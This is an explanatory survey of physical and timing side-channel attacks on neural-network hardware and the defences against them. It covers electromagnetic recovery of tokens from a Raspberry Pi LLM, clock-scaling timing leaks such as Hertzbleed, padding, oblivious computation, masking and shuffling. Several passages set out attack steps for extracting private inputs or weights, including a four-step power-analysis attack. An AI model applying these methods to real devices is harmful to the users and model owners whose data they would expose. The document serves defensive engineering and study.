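Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, tested this with Llama 3.2 1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer. For each new token, the model's last layer takes a list of 2,048 numbers, called the hidden state, and multiplies it by a matrix of fixed weights to give a score to each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary:

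$$z = Wh.$$

This takes about 263 million multiply-adds. They use the same weights in the same order for every token, and only the numbers in the hidden state $h$ change.

The researchers placed an electromagnetic probe under the board, below the processor. They asked the model to say "hello" followed by one of 50 words related to health or privacy, such as "cancer" or "depression", and recorded the emissions from the last layer as it produced that word. They made 2,415 recordings per word and converted each into a spectrogram, an image showing how strong each frequency was at each moment. An image classifier trained on most of the recordings identified the word in the rest with 97.2% accuracy, compared with 2% for guessing. With 250 training recordings per word, its accuracy was 89.0%.

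To find the source of the leak, the researchers hid parts of the spectrogram. Hiding a single section from the middle of the calculation could reduce the classifier's accuracy to almost zero, while hiding sections at the beginning or end had little effect. The processor performs the multiplications in the middle, so the classifier seems to rely on the numbers passing through a fixed sequence of operations.

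Several conditions made the classifier's task easier. The researchers fixed the processor's clock at 1,500 MHz, and their modified software sent an electrical signal that marked when the last layer was running. All the recordings behind the 97.2% figure used the same prompt, so each word always came with the same hidden state and the classifier only had to distinguish 50 fixed calculations.

In a real conversation, the hidden state also depends on the preceding text. Across 17 different prompts, hidden states for the same word had an average cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The average was 0.60 when both the word and the prompt differed. The hidden state therefore still partly reflects the word when the prompt changes, but accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary use. Alhalawani and colleagues acknowledge that changes between recording sessions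 and in clock speed would also make a real attack harder.

To go beyond the 50 words, they trained a second network to estimate the hidden state from the trace, and multiplied the estimate by the model's public weights to rank all 128,256 tokens. For the 50 words in the training data, the correct token ranked first 94.3% of the time. For 25 words outside it, the best version ranked the correct token in the top 100 in 67% of cases, with a median rank of 54, but never in the top five.

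The attack therefore could not recover new words exactly, but the top-ranked tokens may still reveal the subject. For "clinic", an earlier version of the attack suggested related words such as "doctor" and "patient". The training data may partly explain this, since the 50 training words were about health and privacy, and unfamiliar words from other subjects were harder to recover.

The researchers also reconstructed the prompts from the estimated hidden states, and 88.7% of the reconstructions contained the secret word. But each prompt included an instruction to repeat that word, and the hidden state came from just before the model generated it, so the test does not show that an attacker could recover an ordinary question.

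### From a probe on the chip to a power meter

Apart from Kraken's antenna, all these experiments used a sensor on or very near the circuit and took hundreds of millions or billions of samples a second. Maji and colleagues took 250 million, while BarraCUDA found no leak below 5 billion. The necessary rate depends on what the attacker is looking for. Alhalawani and colleagues' recordings work out at about 500 million samples a second, fewer than one per clock cycle, but each recording covered 22.5 milliseconds of calculation and the classifier could use the whole pattern. Kraken's distant receiver took only 4 million samples a second, because it tuned to the chip's clock frequency and recorded how the strength of that signal changed.

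The built-in sensors on data-centre chips are far slower. Energon used seven readings a second, and at that rate each reading would span more than six runs of the last layer on the Raspberry Pi. Qaiss and colleagues note that power counters can help reveal a network's architecture but may be too coarse to extract its weights. A meter for a whole server or rack would also include the power used by other chips, fans and memory.

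A slow meter can still reveal a secret that changes the average power of a whole computation, especially if the attacker can repeat the computation. The earlier attack that inferred a user's age from whole-chip power readings is an example. None of the experiments in this section used a data-centre power meter, so they can't show how much private text one would reveal.

An attacker who got inside a data centre would also face larger chips. Horvath and colleagues expect BarraCUDA to work on them, but an attacker might need a separate probe for each of a chip's many processing blocks. When they reported the attack, NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended preventing physical access. A data centre can do that with locks and guards, but a company that sells its network inside a camera or drone gives every buyer physical access to the chip.

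## When does data-dependent power turn into data-dependent time?

The argument that a fixed network runs in constant time is based on clock cycles, so it applies to elapsed time only if the clock speed doesn't depend on the data. Modern chips keep adjusting their clock speeds, partly to stay within a power limit, and power consumption depends on the data. Data-dependent differences in power can therefore change the running time, so an attacker can detect by timing alone a leak that would normally require a power probe.

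Some operands cause more switching activity than others, so they use more energy per cycle. When a chip would otherwise exceed its power or temperature limit, it lowers its clock frequency, an adjustment called dynamic voltage and frequency scaling. The same instructions then take the same number of cycles but more time.

Suppose a chip draws $P_0$ watts in the background and uses $e$ joules of switching energy per cycle. At clock speed $f$ its power is $P_0 + ef$, so with a power limit $P_{\text{cap}}$ it can run at

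$$f = \min\left(f_{\max},\; \frac{P_{\text{cap}} - P_0}{e}\right).$$

For example, a chip might have a 400-watt power limit, 90 watts of background power and a top speed of 1.4 GHz, and run a job of 1.4 million cycles. If one input uses 0.20 microjoules per cycle, the chip draws 370 watts at full speed and finishes in 1.00 milliseconds. If another uses 0.25 microjoules per cycle, full speed would require 440 watts, so the clock drops to 1.24 GHz and the job takes 1.13 milliseconds. With a limit of 450 watts, both inputs would take 1.00 milliseconds. Real chips lower their voltage along with the clock, which reduces the energy per cycle, so the slowdown is smaller than in this example.

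### Hertzbleed

In *Hertzbleed*, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues (2022) turned this effect into an attack on Intel and AMD processors. They targeted implementations of SIKE, a method for agreeing on encryption keys, that were written as constant-time code. Because the clock responds over milliseconds, too slowly to register a single operation, they designed messages that made thousands of later operations use more or less power depending on one bit of the key. The resulting differences in the server's response time let a remote client recover the whole key without access to a power sensor.

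According to the researchers' website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, Intel stated that all its processors were affected, and neither Intel nor AMD planned to change its microcode. Cloudflare and Microsoft made their versions of SIKE reject the malicious messages, slowing one by 5% and the other by 11%. Mathematicians later broke SIKE with an unrelated attack. The website describes other constant-time libraries as probably affected but only possibly vulnerable, because a library is vulnerable only if the secret influences enough operations to change the processor's clock frequency.

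The team's 2023 follow-up, *DVFS Frequently Leaks Secrets*, extended the attack to other ciphers and to web browsers, where a malicious page could read pixels from another site. The browser attack worked because graphics computations affected the main processor's clock. A spy whose program shares a clock or power budget with the victim's may therefore need to time only their own program. The follow-up still describes the channel as coarse, noisy and hard to exploit.

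### Matrix multiplication on ordinary processors

Three years before Hertzbleed, *DGEMM performance is data-dependent* (Cornebize and Legrand, 2019) reported the same effect in matrix multiplication, the main operation of neural networks. DGEMM is the standard routine for multiplying matrices of 64-bit floating-point numbers. Cornebize and Legrand were trying to predict the speed of a supercomputing benchmark, and their predictions were off because their test matrices held different numbers from the benchmark's.

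In one experiment, every core of several Intel Xeon servers multiplied matrices of 2,048 rows and columns while clock speeds were recorded every second. Multiplication was fastest and clock speeds were highest for matrices filled with a single value. Both were lowest for random matrices and in between for matrices holding a steadily rising sequence. A cache of recent results might explain why constant matrices were fast, but not why the sequence was faster than random numbers. Fewer bit flips could explain both, since neighbouring numbers in a sequence share many bits.

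To test this, Cornebize and Legrand took random numbers and made some of the low-order bits identical in all of them. The more bits the numbers shared, the higher the clock speed and the less time the multiplication took. The result was the same on two other groups of servers.

The effect of constant matrices appeared on five of the nine server groups tested. The other four, which included the only AMD group, showed no difference. Two groups used Intel chips of the same generation, but only one of them was affected, so a developer can't infer from a chip's generation whether it has the problem. The report ends with the open question of whether someone could build a side-channel attack on the effect.

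### Graphics chips at and below the limit

Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, ran double-precision matrix multiplication (DGEMM) on an NVIDIA A100 graphics chip with a 400-watt limit. When each matrix was filled with a single repeated value, the chip drew about 239 watts and performed 19.4 trillion operations a second. With random values, it drew about 398 watts, or 67% more, and performed 18.6 trillion operations a second, about 4% fewer. The repeated values were 2.0 and 0.5, so the chip had no zeros to skip.

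In the same comparison on an AMD server processor, random values raised power by 19%, to about 188 watts, but the processor's limit was 280 watts and the running time hardly changed. The clock explanation predicts this for a chip running well below its power limit.

In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024) tested the A100 on matrices of 2,048 rows and columns, the largest power of two that did not consistently make the chip slow down. They varied the values, their order and the share of zeros. Power draw changed by up to 38%, but the average running time for each number format stayed the same to within microseconds.

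That doesn't exclude very small timing differences. A multiplication of this size takes at least 67 microseconds at the fastest A100 rate reported below for random numbers, so one microsecond could be up to 1.5% of the total. But a chip that skipped zeros to save time should have shown much larger differences as the matrices became sparser.

The time taken by larger multiplications on the same kind of chip does depend on the data. In *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications on GPUs Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!*, He (2024) multiplied matrices of 8,192 rows and columns on an A100. The chip reached 295 trillion operations a second with zeros and 257 trillion with random numbers, a difference He attributes to the power limit. He discovered the effect when one library seemed to be 10% faster than another because a test program had filled its matrices with whole numbers.

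### Different weights on a B300

The largest timing differences come from a newer NVIDIA chip, the B300. While working on Olmo-core, Tao and colleagues compared two ways of sending tokens to experts. One seemed to make the experts' multiplications faster, but it had been using uninitialised memory as weights. The advantage disappeared when both methods used the same kind of random weights.

They then timed two multiplications in isolation, changing only the weights. The grouped one consists of eight separate multiplications, as in a mixture of experts, and the dense one is a single multiplication with the same total amount of arithmetic.

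| Weights | Grouped | Dense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random, normal distribution | 31.059 ms | 24.724 ms |
| Random, uniform distribution | 31.682 ms | 25.829 ms |
| Random sign, same magnitude | 25.979 ms | 24.160 ms |
| All the same value | 20.606 ms | 24.350 ms |
| All zeros | 18.896 ms | 19.424 ms |

Weights of zero cut the grouped time by 39% and the dense time by 21% compared with normally distributed weights. Each figure is the median of five calls from a single run that tested the cases in a fixed order. Tao and colleagues did not record the chip's clock, power or temperature, so they don't attribute the differences to any one cause.

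They decline to call the effect zero-skipping. NVIDIA doesn't document in its public software interfaces that zeros may reduce the work, and a non-zero constant made the grouped multiplication almost as fast as zeros did. A simple account based on bit flips doesn't explain the results either, because the constant hardly changed the time of the dense multiplication. They also considered memory compression, which can speed up the transfer of repetitive data, but found no sign that it was active.

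A separate stress test shows that the B300's clock can produce differences of this general kind. Tao and colleagues ran very large grouped multiplications of various sizes for several seconds each, and the power limiter was active in 99.3% of readings. Across the tests, median clock speed fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz and median throughput from 1,366 to 1,163 trillion operations a second. The weights experiment lasted only about a fifth of a second per case and may not have reached the power limit. It could have, though, because *FinGraV* (2024), a study of power measurement, found that a large multiplication made an AMD graphics chip lower its clock within the first few executions.

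### How often chips run at their limit

For a large class of work on current graphics chips, running at the power limit is normal. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, report that programs for NVIDIA's Tensor Cores routinely reach the limit, which is about 1,000 watts on a B200 and 400 on an H100 NVL. The running time is then approximately

$$t \approx \frac{E}{P_{\text{cap}}},$$

where $E$ is the energy the program uses. Liu and colleagues wrote a multiplication program for the B200 that takes 0.6% more cycles than NVIDIA's best but uses 5.6% less energy. It runs 5.19% faster.

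At the power limit, a remote client who times a program is in effect measuring its energy use, but gets only one total for each request. Correlation power analysis can recover a weight because it uses power measurements from the moment the chip uses that weight. One weight's contribution would be very hard to find in a total that includes billions of other operations. A secret that affects the whole computation, such as the general character of a user's input, is a more plausible target.

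Not all workloads reach the power limit. Liu and colleagues mention training and the prefill phase of language models as examples that do. *CompPow* (2026), a study of power management, also finds that power limits large matrix multiplications, but not a common form of communication between chips. Generating one token at a time for a single user probably leaves power to spare, because the chip spends a lot of time waiting for weights to arrive from memory.

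### Skipped zeros or a slower clock?

Asher and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the A100 in FEATUREBLEED, which uses response times to attack private records. They measured how long the chip's Tensor Core instruction took with different operands, found an average difference of 10,000 cycles, and concluded that the chip skips zeros.

Their evidence on clock speeds is weaker than it first appears. They state that the effect persists when the frequency is locked, but the locked-frequency measurements they present are of energy, not time. Those measurements also come from Intel's AMX, where zeros can save energy without any skipping. They also don't say which clock counted the 10,000 cycles. A slower clock makes each cycle longer without adding any, so a difference in the chip's own cycle count would be evidence for skipping.

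For large multiplications, the evidence favours changes in clock speed as the reason running time depends on the data. Constant matrices run faster even when they contain no zeros, and Gregersen and colleagues found that running times were steady when power stayed below the limit. Bhalachandra and colleagues found that matrices with half their elements set to zero could draw as much power as fully random ones, and saw no sign that the A100 left its multipliers idle for zeros. In a blog post, Ujeniya compared constant, sequential and random matrices on NVIDIA chips and found that the differences in running speed matched differences in average clock speed.

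But the clock may not explain FEATUREBLEED either. The largest network in Asher and colleagues' experiment on network size had about a million weights, and a single inference on it should not bring an A100 close to 400 watts. Unless the chip was processing many inputs at once, the cause could be something else, perhaps in the software around the multiplications. In its reported response to the findings, NVIDIA doesn't name a mechanism.

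A fairly simple experiment could separate the two explanations. A tester would run the same program on zeros, a non-zero constant and random values, first with the clock free to vary and then with it locked at a speed that keeps power well below the limit. For each run, they would record the elapsed time and the chip's cycle count, clock speed and power.

| Measurement | If the chip skips zeros | If the clock responds to power |
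| --- | --- | --- |
| Cycle count | Lower for zeros | Same for all values |
| Time with the clock locked | Shorter for zeros | Same for all values |
| Time for a non-zero constant, clock free | Same as random values | Shorter than random values |
| Clock speed for random values, clock free | Not necessarily lower | Lower than for zeros |

Both could be true of the same chip, in which case locking the clock would shrink the difference but not remove it. Liu and colleagues point out that Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's standard profiler, locks the clock by default. This default suits the locked half of the experiment, but a developer who relied on the profiler alone to check for timing leaks would miss any caused by changes in clock speed.

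### Would real inputs differ enough?

Networks don't normally receive matrices full of zeros, and ordinary inputs differ much less. In Tao and colleagues' table, the two kinds of random weights differ by 2% in the grouped multiplication and 4.5% in the dense one, and these differences may be partly noise in a single run. Gregersen and colleagues found that the spread of the values hardly affected power, while their average and the similarity of neighbouring values affected it more.

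The weights are also the same for every request, so only the activations can reveal a user's input. The number of zeros that ReLU produces gives a rough estimate of the effect. In one of the image networks described earlier, the share of zeros varied by nearly 6% between photographs. If a matrix of zeros used 40% less power than a random one, and the saving was proportional to the share of zeros, those photographs would differ by about 2% in power, and by no more than that in time. This estimate does not apply to many language models, because their activation functions produce few exact zeros.

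A 2 per cent difference in a 100-millisecond computation is 2 milliseconds, which a client on the same local network could detect with a few repetitions if the chip were doing nothing else. The difference is harder to detect on a busy server. If the server processes 32 users' inputs together, one user's data accounts for about 1/32 of the energy, and detecting a signal 32 times weaker takes about 1,000 times as many repetitions. Temperature also causes slow drifts in speed. A cooling fault in one of Cornebize and Legrand's servers caused much larger drops in speed than the matrices did.

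None of these matrix studies tried to recover a secret from a network. The Hertzbleed attack succeeded because it used inputs that made one secret bit affect thousands of operations. An attacker might look for similar inputs to a ReLU network, such as one that sets most of a layer to zero only if a particular weight is large enough. No one has tested whether such inputs exist for a trained network or whether they would change the clock frequency.

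### Locking the clock

An operator can stop the clock speed from varying with the input by fixing it low enough that even the input that draws the most power stays below the limit. In the 400-watt chip example, locking the clock at 1.2 GHz would make both inputs take 1.17 milliseconds. The first would take 17% longer than before, but the second only about 3% longer, because the power limit was already slowing it down. On the B300, a lock at 960 MHz would add about 22% to the time of work that would otherwise run at 1,174 MHz, if its speed depended only on the clock.

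A lower clock may save energy. NVIDIA's *Energy Efficiency GTC* (2024), a set of slides on its data-centre chips, states that the maximum frequency gives the best performance but not the best energy use, and that the most efficient frequency differs between applications. That frequency may not be low enough to prevent the leak, so the operator still has to test the locked frequency with the inputs that draw the most power.

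On ordinary processors, the nearest equivalent is to switch off frequency boost, the feature that raises the clock above its base speed. When the Hertzbleed researchers did this, the frequency stayed fixed and the leak disappeared. They don't recommend it in general because it reduces performance. Cornebize and Legrand's Xeon chips had a base speed of 2.1 GHz and ran at up to 2.4 GHz with all cores busy, so heavy multiplications could take up to 14% longer without boost.

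Switching off boost isn't always enough, because a processor can still slow down when it reaches a power or current limit, according to an Intel statement quoted in BleepingComputer's *New Hertzbleed side channel attack affects Intel AMD CPUs*. The chip overrides its clock setting to stay within these limits, so a fixed clock speed has to be low enough to hold on the hottest day with every other program on the chip working at full load. A hostile operator who controls the power limit could also lower it until the chip started slowing down again. Even if the clock speed stayed constant, a power probe would still pick up the differences in power.

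## How is data independence enforced and tested, and what does it cost?

Padding can hide a data-dependent running time from a remote client, and its price depends on how much the running times vary.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an early-exit network takes 4, 7 or 12 milliseconds, depending on the exit, and that 60%, 25% and 15% of inputs leave at the three exits. The mean is 5.95 milliseconds, and the running time reveals an average of

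$$0.6\log_2\frac{1}{0.6}+0.25\log_2\frac{1}{0.25}+0.15\log_2\frac{1}{0.15}\approx 1.35 \text{ bits}$$

about each input. The owner can remove the leak by holding every reply until 12 milliseconds have passed, which doubles the mean, or reduce it by padding less.

| When the reply goes out | Mean response time | Average leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As soon as it is ready | 5.95 ms | 1.35 bits |
| After 4 or 12 ms | 7.20 ms | 0.97 bits |
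| After 7 or 12 ms | 7.75 ms | 0.61 bits |
| Always after 12 ms | 12.00 ms | 0 bits |

Sending replies after either 7 or 12 milliseconds seems a good tradeoff between delay and average leakage, but the 15% of inputs that take 12 milliseconds are as exposed as they were without padding.

A dishonest provider can choose which inputs leave an early-exit network at a particular exit. In *Weaponizing the Exit*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) considered a cloud company that supplies such a network and runs it in an enclave, where the company can't see the users' images or the answers. Before deployment, the company trains the network so that its confidence on images with a chosen property is low until they reach a particular exit and high there, while its confidence on other images is low at that exit.

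In one test on a face classifier, 14.5% of the images showed white men. Using only running times, the provider found 79% of these images, and 96% of the images it flagged did show white men. The network was no less accurate than one without the attack, so users would have had little reason to suspect it. Across ten properties and several networks, an average of 79% of flagged images had the target property, and the attack found 71% of the images that had it.

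Padding to two possible times might not stop this provider, who could try to steer the chosen images to an exit whose time no other exit shares. Padding to the maximum time would work, but only if the delay were added inside the enclave, because the provider controls the server outside it.

### Waiting and dummy work

Even with padding, someone with a power probe can tell when the computation ends, because an idle chip draws less power. A hostile operating system may also be able to tell, because a waiting enclave stops reading the network's weights.

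To hide the end of the computation from these observers, the chip has to keep working, for example by running the remaining layers and discarding the results. This takes much more processor time than idle padding, which added an average of 7.24% to response times in tests by Asher and colleagues. A processor that is waiting can serve other requests, so the work per request stays at 5.95 milliseconds. With dummy work, every request occupies the processor for the full 12 milliseconds, so the early exits save nothing and the owner might as well run a fixed network.

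Dummy work also has to look like real work. When Tyvodar and colleagues made ReLU take as long as other activation functions, they added the same kind of arithmetic that those functions use, rather than long runs of do-nothing instructions, which could have produced a recognisable signature. Multiplying zeros would also be a poor substitute, because it draws less power than multiplying ordinary numbers. In an early-exit network, the safest choice is to run the real later layers on the real data, then select the right exit's answer without branching.

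Runs that take equal time can still leak information if they leave the machine in different states. The GATEBLEED attack by Kalyanapu and colleagues used such differences to identify early exits.

### Hiding which neurons run

Inside an enclave, an ordinary fixed network needs few changes to become oblivious, and Privado's conditional moves added only about 1% to the running time. The overhead is far higher for a network in which the input determines which neurons run.

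TENNOR, a system from Qu and colleagues, trains neural networks to sort documents and products into categories, using virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX. The last layer of each network has one neuron per category, up to 325,056 in the timing tests. To save time, TENNOR updates only the neurons likely to respond to each training example.

It finds them with locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts neurons into buckets so that similar neurons tend to share one. TENNOR picks $K$ small random sets of features and records which feature is largest in each set. These $K$ winners form the bucket's label. For each example, the software looks in the bucket with the matching label and in neighbouring buckets, whose labels replace up to three winners with the second- or third-largest feature. The number of buckets it looks in is

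$$1 + 2K + 4\binom{K}{2} + 8\binom{K}{3},$$

or 131 for $K = 5$. A batch of 32 examples therefore always makes 4,192 requests, but an operating system that could see which buckets they were for would learn about the examples. TENNOR hides this as follows:

1. It fills each bucket with dummy neurons up to a fixed public size.
2. It arranges the requests in a table, using a sorting method that compares entries in the same order whatever they contain.
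3. It reads every bucket in turn and checks a fixed number of table entries for each one. A branch-free selection copies the neurons into the entries that requested them and rewrites the other entries unchanged.
4. It sorts the table back into its original order, trains the neurons and returns them to their buckets by the same route.

Qu and colleagues prove that someone who knew only the public sizes could produce a memory trace that no efficient test could distinguish from the real one. The proof covers the algorithm but not the compiled program, power use or timing. It also treats the positions of non-zero inputs as public. If the input is a list of word counts, those positions show which words a document contains. Processing the zeros too would hide the positions and add at most 0.07% to the running time.

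On the largest dataset tested for speed, TENNOR with 44 threads was 470 times as fast as a single-threaded version that used oblivious RAM. With 8 threads, it was 157 times as fast. The headline improvement, from 208 hours to 26 minutes, is for a single batch of 32 examples. At that speed, one pass through the 1.78 million training examples would take 24,364 hours, or almost three years. A pass through the smallest dataset would take 30.5 hours.

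Computing every neuron may be faster than choosing among them. Each of the 325,056 neurons has 128 inputs, so computing them all for a batch takes about 1.3 billion multiply-adds, in a fixed order that reveals nothing. The step that hides the non-zero inputs performs about 6.6 billion and, by Qu and colleagues' figures, adds about a second at most. Training needs a few times more work than computing the outputs, but a full layer should still take seconds rather than 26 minutes. Skipping neurons saves time on an unprotected machine, but here hiding the choice seems to take far more time than the skipping saves.

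### Splitting numbers into random shares

None of these methods stops power consumption from depending on the data. A designer can protect against a power probe by changing the numbers that the chip processes, for example by masking, which splits each secret value into random shares.

For example, a chip can split the secret number 20 into two shares modulo 256, where results wrap around to 0 after 255. It draws a random number $r$ from 0 to 255 as one share and calculates $20 - r$ as the other. If $r$ is 200, the other share is 76. In the next run, the shares might be 31 and 245. Each share alone is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, whatever the secret is, so the average power used to process it does not depend on the secret.

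Linear layers are easy to mask because the chip can multiply each share separately. With a weight of 3, the share of 200 gives 600, which wraps around to 88, and the share of 76 gives 228. These add up to 316, which wraps around to 60, the correct product of 3 and 20. For a whole neuron,

$$\sum_i w_i r_i + \sum_i w_i (x_i - r_i) = \sum_i w_i x_i.$$

The chip therefore runs the layer twice, once for each set of shares, and never multiplies the real inputs. This also protects the weights against correlation power analysis, because an attacker who doesn't know $r_i$ can't predict the products.

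*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) presented the first neural-network hardware with masking, for a network whose weights are all 1 or −1. Its arithmetic did not wrap around, so subtracting a random mask $r$ from a pixel value $x$ leaked information about $x$ through the sign of the result. $x - r$ is positive about 75% of the time when $x$ is above 128, but only about 25% of the time when it is below. The design protected the sign bit with balanced logic, which pairs each gate with one that computes the opposite result so that the pair uses roughly the same power either way. The sign still became detectable after about 40,000 traces. Later designs use arithmetic that wraps around, so there is no separate sign bit to protect.

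Activation functions are harder to mask. ReLU depends on whether a total is negative, which neither share reveals on its own. In arithmetic modulo 256, the numbers from 128 to 255 represent negative totals. A share of 200 can belong to a positive or a negative total, because adding 76 gives 20, while adding 36 gives 236, which represents −20. Adding the shares would reveal the sign, but it would also put the secret total in a register.

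The chip has to work out the top bit of the sum from the carries, one bit at a time, while keeping every intermediate result masked. This requires AND operations on split bits. If $a = a_0 \oplus a_1$ and $b = b_0 \oplus b_1$, where $\oplus$ is 0 for equal bits and 1 for different ones, then

$$ab = a_0b_0 \oplus a_0b_1 \oplus a_1b_0 \oplus a_1b_1.$$

The two middle terms mix shares from different sides, so the circuit combines them with a fresh random bit before using them. It also stores them in registers, because signals arriving at slightly different times can briefly combine both shares. MaskedNet uses a chain of 19 small lookup tables to find the sign of one total.

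### What masking costs and what it stops

Four designs give an idea of the overhead. MaskedNet combined masking with balanced logic. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) masked the whole network. *Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues) put the masked circuits in a software-programmable coprocessor, so the owner can switch masking on or off for each layer. *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues, 2022) did the masking entirely in software and split the weights as well as the inputs.

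| Design | Cost of masking |
| --- | --- |
| *MaskedNet* | 2.3 times the clock cycles, 2.7 times the lookup tables |
| *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware* | 5.4 times the product of area and time, or 4.7 with a faster adder |
| *Hardware-Software Co-design* | About twice the clock cycles (4,997 to 10,150) |
| Athanasiou and colleagues, fully connected networks | About 5 times the running time |
| Athanasiou and colleagues, convolutional networks | 2 to 3 times the running time |

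These figures are for small networks that use whole numbers or fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of binary places. Splitting floating-point numbers loses too much precision, so the owner of a floating-point network would have to convert it first. The coprocessor's figure leaves out circuit area, because the masking circuits are on the chip even when switched off.

Splitting a secret into two shares stops attacks that use the average power at one moment, but other statistics can still reveal the secret. Suppose a chip splits a secret bit into two shares and processes both at once. If the bit is 0, the shares are equal, so the chip processes either no ones or two. If the bit is 1, the shares differ, so it processes one. The average number of ones is the same in both cases, but the power varies only when the bit is 0. An attack that uses this difference in spread, or combines the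 power at two moments, is called a second-order attack.

An ordinary attack on MaskedNet succeeded after 200 traces with its random numbers switched off, but still failed after 100,000 with them on. A second-order attack on the activation function needed only about 3,700 traces to succeed with them on. Splitting values into more shares would raise the order of attack needed, but would also add overhead. The later design in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware* also randomised which neuron the chip computed first, and withstood a second-order attack with 3 million traces.

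Masking can protect the weights while leaving the user's input exposed. When Dubey and colleagues tested their coprocessor with a million traces, the $t$-test showed a leak only while the chip was loading the pixels, before it had split them into shares. They removed the leak by preparing the shares in advance. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware* treats input privacy as out of scope.

Masking can also fail because of physical effects that its mathematics doesn't account for. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) notes that a later attack used power leakage caused by heat to break a masked design that used wrap-around arithmetic.

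### Shuffling the multiplications

Shuffling adds less overhead than masking. The chip does the same multiplications in a random order, so the attacker can't tell which multiplication produced which part of the power trace. If a neuron has 100 multiplications, the one the attacker wants falls at a given moment in 1% of runs. The correlation at that moment drops to about a hundredth of its unshuffled value, so the attack needs about 10,000 times as many traces. If the attacker instead sums the power over all 100 multiplications, the sum always includes the right one but also the noise from the other 99, so the increase is closer to 100-fold.

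The usual way to choose the order is the Fisher-Yates algorithm. It starts with a list of the $N$ multiplications in their original order. For each position $i$ from $N-1$ down to 1, it draws a random number $r$, calculates

$$j = r \bmod (i+1),$$

and swaps entries $i$ and $j$. The remainder requires a division, and Ganesan and colleagues found that the power used by the division reveals $j$. An attacker can then undo every swap and put the pieces of the trace back in order.

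Puškáč and colleagues disguise the number being divided. Suppose $i + 1$ is 7 and $r$ is 12, so the remainder $j$ should be 5. The chip stores two secret numbers, such as 3 and 5, whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. It multiplies 12 by 3 and adds a random multiple of 7, such as 28, to get 64. Dividing 64 by 7 leaves $t = 1$, so the division exposes 64 and 1 but not 5. The chip then multiplies $t$ by 5 to get $j = 5$, using only doubling, adding and subtracting.

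This took 4% longer than ordinary shuffling for a layer of 100 neurons and 0.49% longer for 1,000. On a Cortex-M4, correlation power analysis failed to recover the weights of a small network. Puškáč and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try $2^{45}$ combinations of secret numbers for a layer with 20 inputs.

That estimate may be too optimistic, because the secret numbers stay the same from run to run. In every run with the same $t$ at the first swap, the same multiplication ends up last. An attacker who can read $t$ from the division could collect those runs and attack that multiplication as if the chip had not shuffled it. Drawing new secret numbers for every run would prevent this. The published method also subtracts only when the intermediate result is too large, so a programmer would have to write that step without a branch.

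### Skipping multiplications at random

A group led by Ding proposed the MACPruning defence in 2025 to improve both security and speed. The network's owner marks the pixels that matter most to its accuracy. In the first layer, the chip always processes those pixels but skips each of the others with a fixed probability, such as 50%. The multiplications therefore happen at different times in each run, and the attacker doesn't know which products are in the running total.

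Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026), in *Double Strike*, broke their own version of this defence on a Cortex-M4, since the original code was not public. The chip runs different instructions for an important pixel, an unimportant pixel that it processes and one that it skips. Each case leaves a power pattern of a different length and shape. The attack has four steps:

1. Find the three patterns, using knowledge of the code and the chip.
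2. Slide them along each trace to label every multiplication.
3. Set the skipped pixels to zero in the attacker's copy of each input.
4. Cut out the sections for important pixels, join them end to end so that they line up across traces, and run correlation power analysis.

Casalino and colleagues targeted 35 weights, seven in each of five neurons, of which 25 were important and 10 were not. With up to 50,000 traces, ordinary correlation power analysis recovered 3 of the important weights from the protected network. After the four steps, it recovered 24. It also recovered all 10 unimportant weights, because the processor leaked information about each weight during the next multiplication as well. The researchers gave the attack the correct earlier weights before it targeted each new one, whereas a real attacker's errors could build up.

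They argue that removing the branches would not make the defence secure. An attacker who can still tell processing from skipping can mark every pixel that the chip never skips as important. If the chip skips unimportant pixels half the time, the chance that it processes a given unimportant pixel in all 20 of 20 runs is about one in a million. The researchers didn't test this version of the attack.

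Random skipping therefore means that differences in power between operations can reveal secrets again, which a fixed sequence of multiplications had prevented. Running a dummy multiplication in place of each skipped one could hide which were skipped, but it would lose the time saved and make the timing of the multiplications predictable again.

### Testing an implementation

Statistical tools such as dudect check whether a program's running time depends on its data. The tester picks two groups of inputs, typically one fixed input and many random ones, and times the program on both. The measurements are taken in a random order so that slow changes in temperature or load affect both groups equally. Welch's $t$-test then compares the mean running times. The tester doesn't need to know how the processor works.

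Testing for leaks can take a long time. Detecting a leak a hundredth the size of the noise requires about 400,000 runs per group. If each inference takes 10 milliseconds, testing a single pair of groups takes more than two hours.

The choice of groups matters as much as their size. Random inputs may never reach the special cases that attackers look for, such as an exponential too large to represent, so a tester should include very large numbers, subnormal numbers and inputs that are mostly zero. Tyvodar and colleagues left out infinities and the special value for an undefined result, so their guarantee doesn't cover them. If the weights are secret, the tester also has to compare different sets of weights while holding the input fixed.

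The same $t$-test works on power traces. A good test includes a control, in which switching off a masked design's random numbers should make the leak appear. If it doesn't, the equipment is not sensitive enough for a pass to be trusted. MaskedNet used this control and also ran a second-order attack, which showed that 100,000 traces were far more than enough to extract information from its setup.

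Even so, 100,000 traces, the number used to test some published designs, can be too few to expose a leak in another circuit. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware* also describes a masked adder that halved the product of area and time, but its leak became statistically significant only after 270,000 measurements.

Inspecting the compiled code for branches, memory addresses and instruction times that depend on secrets can cover every input at once. The inspection has to cover the exact program that will run, because no compiler setting is safe for all code. Tyvodar and colleagues advise against unoptimised builds, while Qu and colleagues compiled TENNOR without optimisation to stop the compiler from adding branches, and each choice may be right for the code involved.

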